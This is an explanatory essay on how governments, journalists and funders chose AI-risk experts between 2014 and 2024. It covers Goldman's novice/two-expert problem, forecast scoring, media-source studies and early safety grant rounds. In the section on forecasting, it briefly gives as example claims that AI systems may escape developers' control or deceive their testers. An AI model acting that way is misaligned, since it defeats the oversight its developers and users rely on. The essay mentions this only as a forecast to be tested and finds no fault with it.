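# How governments, journalists and funders chose AI risk experts, 2014–2024, and how those experts' forecasts fared

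## What does a non-expert have to go on when AI experts disagree?

Since about 2014, researchers, company founders and philosophers have argued in public over whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most of the legislators, newspaper editors, charitable foundations and international officials who had to act on that argument could not judge it for themselves. They decided which experts to believe by using selection cues, which are outward signs that a non-expert uses to pick an expert, such as a prize, a professorship, an employer, a run of good predictions or a famous name.

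A legislator with no training in AI may have a month to decide how to vote on an AI safety bill. One distinguished computer scientist testifies that AI could wipe out humanity, and another calls the fear baseless. Comparing their awards may not show the legislator whom to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning of extinction, while LeCun dismissed the idea. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio also disagreed with LeCun over a California bill.

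When experts disagree, a non-expert faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), named the novice/two-expert problem. Socrates raises it in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to judge the experts by them, and so can't check claims against existing knowledge as scientists do with their colleagues. An expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can apply them to new questions, but someone with a reputation for expertise may lack both the beliefs and the ability to apply them.

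Goldman listed five sources of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A prize, an employer and a forecasting record each fall under at least one of these, but fame counts only as a rough sign of what other experts think.

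### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments because most of the premises lie inside the field. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Nor can the novice judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other offers no rebuttal, the first probably knows more. But he concedes that a well-coached speaker can look well informed. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. The two are especially hard to tell apart in a committee hearing, where each witness has only a few minutes.

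Credentials are easier to check. A degree or prize shows that other experts judged its holder to have mastered the methods of a field, which is why Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. But in a lasting dispute, both sides usually have them. Levy cites Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials also reflect past work. Thomas Grundmann's chapter *Experts* gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a renowned virologist who went on to dispute that a virus causes AIDS. A Turing Award for neural networks is good evidence that the winner understood them at the time of the work, but weaker evidence that the winner can predict what governments and companies will do with them thirty years later.

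An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A legislator can use that difference without knowing any oncology, but looking at interests stops helping when both experts have something at stake. An AI company's chief scientist has a reason to call the product safe, and a researcher whose grants come from donors worried about extinction has a reason to keep concluding that the risk is serious. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was worse still, since researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and their colleagues' agreement would then reflect the same bias.

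Goldman put most hope in track records. He argued that novices can check some of an expert's past claims even if they can't judge the present ones, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be plain to everybody later. Almost nobody in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If an expert repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude that the expert has some way of knowing that the novice lacks, without understanding how it works.

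Experts' track records are also an imperfect guide. Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally have access to them, and Grundmann notes that experts in many disciplines make few predictions that outsiders can check. Levy adds that people on opposite sides of a dispute tend to disagree about what counted as a success.

Track records can become less informative when experts defer to the colleagues who have the best ones. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists who estimate the bias of a coin. Each scientist tosses the coin and also takes in the opinions of the colleagues who best predicted earlier tosses. Every record is public and correct. In a comparison version, the scientists rate one another in the same way but ignore each other's opinions. The scientists who took in their colleagues' opinions ended up less accurate, and high standing among them was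 a poorer guide to who was right, because they settled too early on the views of a few. This is a toy model, and the harm in it comes from scientists deferring to each other, so it is stronger evidence against trusting a field's most admired members than against scoring old forecasts.

### Why a count of heads can add little

The remaining cue, and seemingly the easiest to use, is how many other experts agree with each side. A larger number is stronger evidence only if the extra experts aren't simply adopting someone else's view. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that ten thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. If 300 researchers sign a letter and 30 sign the reply, the difference in numbers is therefore not enough reason to side with the 300.

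He made the point with Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let H be the claim in dispute, X the fact that one expert believes it and Y the fact that another does. The two beliefs together multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a novice starts at even odds that a claim is true, and each expert is right about questions of this kind 80% of the time. One expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which takes the novice from 50% to 80%. If a second expert has worked the matter out separately and agrees, the odds go up by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert simply copies the first, they would agree whether the first was right or wrong, so the novice stays at 80%. Someone who echoes a colleague only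 40% of the time, but equally often whether the colleague is right or wrong, also adds nothing. For a further opinion to count, Goldman requires that its holder be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An independent experiment would meet this condition, and so would a serious attempt to find flaws in the colleague's reasoning.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an unjustified assumption. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, Alves and Posselt explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster. The people who repeat the forecaster's predictions know nothing about weather, but they may still be good judges of forecasters because they have seen how this one's earlier predictions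 turned out. On this view, deferring to someone is a kind of testimony about them, so a novice who is unsure whether the forecaster is any good learns something from how many people follow the forecaster and how sensible those people are.

In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett suggests that the novice ask whether they could have predicted that two experts would agree. If one was certain to follow the other, their two opinions are worth one. If the follower might well have chosen to follow somebody else, the choice is some evidence. Barnett also shows that numbers can mislead even when nobody copies anybody. Suppose one person judges the sex of chicks by a rule about head movements, and millions use a different rule about how a chick struts. Both rules are right 90% of the time, and everybody applies their own rule perfectly. When the lone judge says female and the millions say male, the novice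 has no good reason to side with the millions, because there are only two pieces of evidence, one from each rule.

Some signatures on the AI letters are better evidence than others. A signature from a former student of the letter's organiser is almost predictable, so it gives an outsider little new information. Bengio was not known for warnings of extinction before 2023, so his joining Hinton gave an outsider more. But both men were reacting to the same few chatbots in the same few months, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be, and an outsider can't tell how much weaker from a list of names.

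### Can a novice solve the problem at all?

Levy accepts that the five sources are the right things to look at, but thinks novices lack the expertise to use them well. To judge whether a field's consensus comes from its members relying too much on each other, for instance, a novice has to know how much they should rely on each other, and that differs between glaciology and computational linguistics. Levy argues that people instead extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the big universities trusts their professors, while someone who trusts a dissident network trusts the experts it puts forward. Both check credentials, so checking credentials doesn't distinguish one from the other.

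Levy would improve the environment in which novices get information rather than coach the novices themselves. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments and traders created substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants equivalents for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and the institutions people already trust endorse well-tested claims. He grants that this could give governments or companies power that they would abuse. Grundmann gives similar but simpler advice, which is to trust science as an institution to select minimally competent people and then follow the consensus among them.

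Both proposals fit climate change and vaccines, where a consensus exists and the task is to get people to hear it. They fit AI risk badly, because the scientists disagreed among themselves and for most of the decade no body had the standing to say what they agreed on. Harry Collins and Robert Evans described the general problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They observed that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials must keep deciding who the experts are before the science is settled. Better institutions would help future legislators, but a legislator who has to vote now should ask what exactly each witness is an expert in.

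### Which field does AI risk belong to?

The sociologists of science Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that outsiders tend to confuse. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while people with interactional expertise know enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who do. Collins himself is the model for interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists hunting for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their work without being able to run the experiments.

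Formal qualifications are a poor guide to this distinction. After the Chernobyl accident contaminated the fells of Cumbria in northern England, government scientists came to advise farmers on their sheep. The farmers had no relevant degrees, but they knew how sheep graze and where rainwater runs on those hills. Collins and Evans count them as contributors whose knowledge in some respects exceeded that of the scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", using the example of a manager of a large scientific project. The manager may never have worked in the specialities involved, but manages better because they once did research in a related one.

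It is unclear which field an expert on AI risk should come from. An argument that AI could cause human extinction has many steps. Systems would have to become capable enough, which is a question for machine learning. They would have to be likely to pursue aims their makers did not intend and cannot correct, which is partly a question for machine learning and partly for a newer body of theory. Such a system would have to get past human defences, which specialists in computer security, biology or military affairs understand better than most programmers. And companies and governments would have to fail to stop it in time, which is a question about institutions. Nobody contributes to all of these fields. In 2014 few people tried to connect the steps, and several of them were philosophers. The subject of AI risk had hardly any of the degree courses and journals by which outsiders recognise a discipline.

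Each side could therefore accuse the other of what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence. A machine-learning professor could say that the people writing about extinction had never trained a large model. Those writers could answer that training models doesn't teach anyone how a society responds to one. Levy points out that spotting a trespasser also takes expertise. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Physics is part of climate science, so Happer can't be dismissed simply as an outsider. Machine learning is part of AI risk in the same way. A pioneer of neural networks has contributory expertise on some steps in the argument, has something like referred expertise on others, and may know no more than any well-read citizen about how governments behave.

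It helps to sort a witness's statements into capability claims, risk claims and policy advice. A capability claim is about what AI systems will be able to do and when, such as "within five years an AI will write most commercial software". A risk claim is about harm that AI will or may cause, such as "such systems may escape their developers' control". Policy advice is about what to do, for example "the state should license large training runs". Levy makes a similar distinction about the Covid pandemic, where someone who can judge well how a virus will evolve would typically lack the competence to say whether a lockdown would do more good than harm. Similarly, an AI researcher might predict the growth of language models almost to the month but be wrong about whether they are dangerous, or be right about the danger but recommend a law that doesn't reduce it.

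The sorting also shows where two witnesses disagree. LeCun was calm partly because he believed that large language models would not by themselves lead to human-level intelligence. Evidence can bear on that claim within a few years. If he and Hinton had agreed about capabilities and disagreed only about whether people could keep control of very capable machines, the legislator would have had to wait much longer for evidence.

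### What scoring can and cannot settle

Capability claims are where track records ought to work best, provided that the forecaster gives a probability and a date. Once the outcome is known, forecasters speak of a resolved question, and the usual mark for it is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some writers, Huang among them, subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better.)

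Suppose one forecaster gives an AI a 10% chance of passing a certain exam by the end of next year, and another gives it a 40% chance. If the AI passes, the first scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and the second scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If it doesn't pass, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

The result of a single question is weak evidence of which expert is the better forecaster. Suppose one expert gives an AI a 40% chance of passing an examination and another gives it 10%. Neither has said that it will pass or that it won't. If 40% is exactly right, the AI will still fail six times in ten, and each time the worse forecaster, who said 10%, will get the better score. This is much less likely over twenty unconnected questions of the same kind. The expert who says 10% to all of them gets the better total score only if fewer than five of the events happen, and the chance of that is about one in twenty.

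Questions about AI are usually related, though. Whether a system passes a law exam, wins a mathematics medal or repairs a program depends heavily on the general pace of progress, so a forecaster who guesses that pace correctly will probably get most of the questions right. Twenty such results may hold little more information than a handful, just as the agreement of many followers adds little evidence in Goldman's guru example because they all rely on the guru.

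Comparing experts' forecasts with outcomes doesn't work for extinction. Suppose that at the end of 2023 one expert puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and that both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first forecast then implies about a 99.6% chance that humanity survives to the end of 2026, and the second about 99.96%. Humanity's survival to that date would shift the odds between the two experts by less than half of one percent. Anyone scoring the forecasts in 2100 would have to be alive to do it, so the expert who said 1% would get the better score. That would happen nine times in ten even if the true chance had been 10%.

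Some risk claims are easier to check because they can come true or fail within a few years. These include warnings with a near date, warnings about smaller harms such as fraud, and claims about intermediate steps, for instance that AI systems will deceive their testers. Forecasting tournaments that compared superforecasters (generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts) with experts in the subject have asked both short-range questions about AI and long-range questions about catastrophe. Good scores on the short-range questions are evidence of skill at those questions. Treating them as evidence of skill at forecasting extinction assumes that the same skill applies to both, which no score so far can test.

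### The decade in outline

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the case for existential risk to a wide audience. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The US Senate held hearings that year, and governments met for a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November. In 2024 the European Union's AI Act entered into force, California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill, and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

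## Whom did journalists turn to on AI, and why?

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, two of the best-known people who warned the public about AI in 2014, were famous for other work. Hawking was a theoretical physicist, and Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

In May of that year Hawking and three other scientists argued in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, started from a new Johnny Depp film about machine intelligence. They wrote that no law of physics stops anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than a brain does. They added that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design and might be impossible to control in the long run. They complained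 that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

Only one of the four authors, Stuart Russell, worked on AI. He was a computer scientist at Berkeley and the co-author of a textbook on the subject. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. It listed the authors' posts, prizes and books at the foot of the article, but did not mention that three of them were advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, one of the four institutes they had praised. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) mentioned the connection on its website. The interest was modest, but people outside the field can judge it more easily than they can judge an argument about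 superhuman machines.

In December Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. For the other side, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot and the only person in the article who built AI systems. Carpenter thought people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time", though he admitted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

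Musk's best-known warning also answered a question, from the audience at an MIT aerospace conference in October. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports his guess that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He also said that "we are summoning the demon" and called for regulation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared him to Iron Man and explained that the world listens when such a prominent pioneer worries about AI. Neither Hawking nor Musk put a date or a probability on the danger, so nobody could score their warnings later.

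Most of the discussion of existential risk from AI in the British press came from a handful of people. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched UK newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had founded the Cambridge centre in 2012 with a philosopher and a co-founder of Skype, and for some years he and the centre dominated the discussion. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared throughout, and Musk appeared more often from 2015. This was a blogger's survey that did not count quotations, and her search would have missed articles that described the danger in other words.

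Quoting a philosopher like Bostrom was reasonable, because he had written a book about AI risk when few machine-learning researchers had studied it. Quoting an astronomer or a rocket-maker is harder to defend on the same grounds, unless they had read people like Bostrom closely and could report the argument well.

### Most AI news was business news

Two hundred articles in sixteen years is very few. A newspaper reader in the late 2010s was much more likely to read about AI in a story about a product. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarised the results. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products,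 announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. About 33% of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and about 17% were academics. Government supplied about a sixth as many sources as industry. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

Industry sources make up a large share partly because of the choice of stories. A reporter writing about a new phone will naturally quote the company that makes it, but that is little evidence of whom the same reporter would ask about the dangers of AI. The figure for Musk also needs care, since an article can mention him without quoting him.

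A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* covered only academics. Researchers used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain, and another 150 in the United States, then counted how often each name appeared alongside AI-related words in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019.

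Most of these academics had no mentions at all and a few had a great many. The researchers therefore used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for lopsided counts. In outline, it treats the logarithm of a person's expected number of mentions, μ, as a sum of contributions from five factors:

$$\log \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{citations}) + \beta_2(\text{industry tie}) + \beta_3(\text{field}) + \beta_4(\text{career length}) + \beta_5(\text{gender})$$

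An industry tie was the strongest predictor of news mentions. It is coded as 1 if a person has one and 0 if not, so having one multiplies expected mentions by $e^{\beta_2}$ when the other factors are equal. This multiplier was 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States, with a large margin of uncertainty. There was no statistically significant link between mentions and citations.

The gap is also large without a regression. The 16% of academics with industry ties had 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. In Britain, they had eight to nine times as many mentions per person as colleagues without such ties, and in the United States about eleven times as many.

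Mentions were also concentrated on very few people. The ten most mentioned academics received 76.9% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while the ten most cited received 7.5% and 3.6%. Well over half of the 300 had no mentions, though together they had more than half of the citations. Only twelve people in the two countries had more than 30 mentions each. Nine of them had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

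Journalists clearly did not choose sources by how much other researchers respected them, as far as citations measure that. Everyone in the sample was among the most cited academics in their country, and those with more citations were not detectably more likely to get into the news. This doesn't mean that journalists preferred obscure academics, since the sample included none. A list of the most cited academics would not have been an ideal list of sources on existential risk either. People cite a paper on image recognition because it helps them recognise images, which doesn't show that its author understands existential risk.

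### Why the same names kept coming up

The Reuters Institute also interviewed British technology journalists, and their explanations had little to do with judging expertise. A reporter with a deadline goes back to people who have already given quick, interesting quotes, because a new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. One journalist said reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" and stay with them too long. This favours good talkers, whom Levy thought novices would mistake for experts. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had web traffic targets, which gave them a reason to return to subjects that had drawn readers before.

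Companies made journalists' work easier. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Many university press offices could not match companies' efforts.

Some journalists also admitted to taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the story around them, which a tabloid reporter described as close to stealing. Once a researcher has appeared in one article, more appearances follow. Outlets also reuse quotes openly. Kedmey (2014) reported Musk's remarks for *TIME*, citing the *Washington Post*, in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, which *Fortune* then republished. A reader of all three might have thought that three newsrooms had separately decided Musk was worth hearing on AI. Goldman's guru and followers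 are a fair model of this, since each repetition was nearly certain once the first report was out.

Fame may also lead to industry posts, rather than the reverse. Large technology companies had been hiring well-known AI researchers, often in arrangements that let them keep a university job. One journalist complained that every academic in the field ended up at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. If companies hire people who are already famous, people with industry ties will have more news mentions even without help from a company's press office. The study's totals combine each person's mentions over the whole period, so they can't show whether the mentions or the industry post came first. Comparing the same people's mentions before and after a company hired them would help settle this.

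The order hardly matters to a reader. An academic from this group of 300 who appeared in the news was more likely than not to have a tie to industry, and the university title alone would not have revealed it.

### Canada, New York and Germany

Reporters in Canada relied heavily on one scientist, Yoshua Bengio. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) studied newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and found his name nearly 500 times in 344 of them. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, came up more often than Bengio and a few other Canadian computer scientists and entrepreneurs. Hawking was the most cited critic of AI, with 71 mentions, and social scientists were almost absent. In the full French report, *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues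 add that Bengio appeared more in French-language papers and Geoffrey Hinton more in English-language ones. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage was in the business pages.

One Canadian journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it. That is a good reason to ask Bengio what a neural network can do, but a weaker one for asking him whether AI will be good for society. Dandurand and colleagues object that he and his fellow scientists were advocates with a stake in the technology's success. Some also held senior positions in the organisations that promoted AI or distributed public money for it. Scientists who spoke to reporters were in effect also speaking for an AI programme to which the federal government had committed more than $1 billion.

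In a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology (Barakat, 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The other 33% came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Reporters treated working for a company as the normal qualification, calling industry people "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

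Barakat's figure is less reliable than the Reuters Institute's. She does not say how many articles she read, and at least one was about a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a group studying hate speech. Journalists quote people from industry in such a story because they are parties to the dispute, not for their expertise. A newspaper that reported a lot of corporate news could therefore quote company people 67% of the time and still turn to academics whenever it wanted an expert judgment.

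*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a different pattern in German newspapers and magazines. The study covered 905 articles about text-generating AI, published in ten titles between November 2022 and April 2024. The researchers used software to find names, then classified by hand everyone the articles quoted. Of the 1,247 speakers who commented on language models, 30.1% came from business, 29.8% from science, and about 12% were politicians or officials. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared most often, but each accounted for less than 3% of the total, and only 17% of the people quoted appeared in more than one article.

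Industry's share in Germany was close to the 33% in the British study of 2018, but the share of scientists was much higher than the 17% for academics in Britain. So industry can have a large share without crowding out scientists, and the claim that industry dominates AI news is too general. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since the British one covered all kinds of AI and the German one covered only text generators after the launch of ChatGPT. The difference could come from the country, the period or the subject.

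But when Lüders and colleagues classified the speakers by kind of expertise, they found no such balance. They divided Collins and Evans's idea of contributory expertise into the skill of building AI systems and scientific knowledge of how those systems work. Among the speakers with some relevant expertise, about 41% were builders, and four-fifths of those came from companies. Only about 20% offered scientific knowledge. Another 25% judged AI's ethical and social consequences, and half of these were scientists too. German reporters did quote plenty of scientists, but often about what AI might do to schools or jobs. Readers would have found far fewer scientists giving an independent opinion on whether a company's claims about its own system were true. These findings are tentative, because two coders working separately did not agree on the categories well enough for firm conclusions.

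Not everyone thinks the press has been too friendly to industry. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage and stories about killer robots. He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that journalists play up possible human extinction at the expense of present problems such as discrimination. Nielsen grants that such stories exist but thinks they are not typical. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant, though most of that research dates from before 2023.

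### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the four non-profits that Hawking and his co-authors had praised, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Bengio, Russell, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it, so reporters could cite both respected scientists and famous names. In early May, Hinton left Google and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

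These events gave reporters new people to quote about extinction. In Nerlich's survey of the British press, the main voices before 2023 were Rees, Bostrom and Musk, and in 2023 Hinton and Altman joined them. Journalists who wanted a warning could now quote some of the people who had invented the technology or were selling it, instead of an astronomer like Rees. Hinton was especially useful because he had a Turing Award and had just left Google, so his warning was unlikely to be taken for company publicity.

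The May statement also makes the older figures on sources harder to interpret, because a count of industry sources no longer shows which way the coverage leans. In the British study of 2018, a quote from an executive usually came with a product announcement. After May 2023, an executive might be promoting a product, warning of extinction or doing both in the same interview.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with coverage from the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as somebody making a statement or giving a warning. The number of articles rose more than sixfold. The share of language about warnings tripled,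 and references to statements and to people in leading positions also became more common, which suggests that journalists were quoting experts, executives and politicians more. Two people also read 400 sentences about danger for the study. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

The letters did not cause all of this. Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which came four months before the pause letter, and their data end the day after the extinction statement. Much of the new worry was about fraud, cheating in exams and other everyday misuse. Among sentences about danger, the share describing vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, from about 15% to just under 30%. Talk of extinction would probably fall into this category, but the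 researchers did not count it separately.

Lüders and colleagues counted speakers in the German papers month by month, including the period around the pause letter. At first the papers mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or felt its effects but had no special knowledge of it. In April 2023, just after the letter, that group fell to 15% of speakers, behind the builders at 35% and those judging the ethics at 18%. The researchers think the letter may have made editors look for people who could assess a dangerous technology. But the mix changed again from July to September, when those judging the ethics became the most prominent, and the researchers knew of no event that could explain it. If the mix can change that much without an obvious cause, the letter may not explain the April shift either.

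Some critics thought the new coverage repeated the old mistake. Dandurand and colleagues complained in April 2023 that reports on the pause letter dwelt on a distant future and overshadowed documented harms such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. Reporters still turned to a few eminent computer scientists, and Bengio, whom the same researchers had described as an advocate for AI, was now warning that it could destabilise democracy. A later commentary in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, quotes a critic who mainly blames Bengio and Hinton for a negative view of AI that has slowed its adoption in Canada. Canadian newspapers had made both men the country's best-known authorities on AI while they were promoting it, and they kept that standing after they changed their minds.

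## How did funders decide which AI risk researchers to back?

Funders had months to choose experts, while reporters had an afternoon, and funders could pay specialists to read the candidates' work. But in 2015 hardly anyone had worked on AI risk, so few candidates had a track record in the field and few people were qualified to judge them.

The first large round of grants grew out of a private meeting that the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together 79 people. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind, and no journalists attended. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for the meeting. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether machines could rapidly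 improve themselves to superhuman intelligence.

On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter recommended research on making AI do what people want and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", but did not mention extinction. Its first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed it.

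Musk gave the institute $10 million four days later. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He may have read too much into the number of signatures. The letter was so mild that a researcher could sign it while thinking extinction a fantasy, so the signatures were good evidence that the field would welcome safety research but weak evidence of what it thought about existential risk. The list also wasn't what first persuaded Musk, since he had already warned about AI in public and had spoken at the meeting.

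### The 2015 grant round

The Future of Life Institute then ran a competition much like those of a government science agency, under rules set out in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Applicants first sent a short summary with a budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the stronger applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank them.

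The reviewers scored each proposal on its expected benefit per dollar. Their criteria included the proposal's scientific merit, its chance of success multiplied by its importance if it succeeded, and the applicant's qualifications. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to attract people from other fields. The round therefore depended less on reputation than most ways of choosing an expert, though reviewers still saw every applicant's CV.

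Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied to the Future of Life Institute, asking for $105 million in total. The institute chose 37 and awarded about $7 million, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), though a later page of the institute's gives $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy. Russell received $342,727, the most for a single project. Other winners' topics included the law of autonomous weapons and proofs that software behaves as intended.

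Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, and their grants make up about half of the total, mainly because of Bostrom's. Some overlap was inevitable because the institute had tried to invite the people most interested in the subject. Still, applicants who missed the January meeting were competing with several people who had attended.

Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project (called Coefficient Giving since 2025), which advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. It was then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff read the first-round applications, decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, and added $1,186,000.

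Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel on Open Philanthropy's behalf. He argued for 11 proposals that the staff thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten went forward and four won grants. In a review written about 18 months into the projects, Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that he had been a good influence. This is weak evidence, because Amodei sat on the panel that approved them.

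In the same review, the staff said they thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow and another nine were promising enough that they might have funded them directly, but acknowledged that they had not studied any of them in depth. They had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as AI safety to get the money. Competitions are vulnerable to this because reviewers can check whether a proposal is good computer science much more easily than whether it will make a future AI safer.

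The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several researchers complained that so small a sum was not worth a long proposal. Some strong candidates from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the training of the large neural networks behind current AI, was under-represented among the winners.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

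Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder, and its choices depended heavily on its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that philanthropy relies on many judgment calls. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that the organisation deliberately gave a few people, including him, most of the say.

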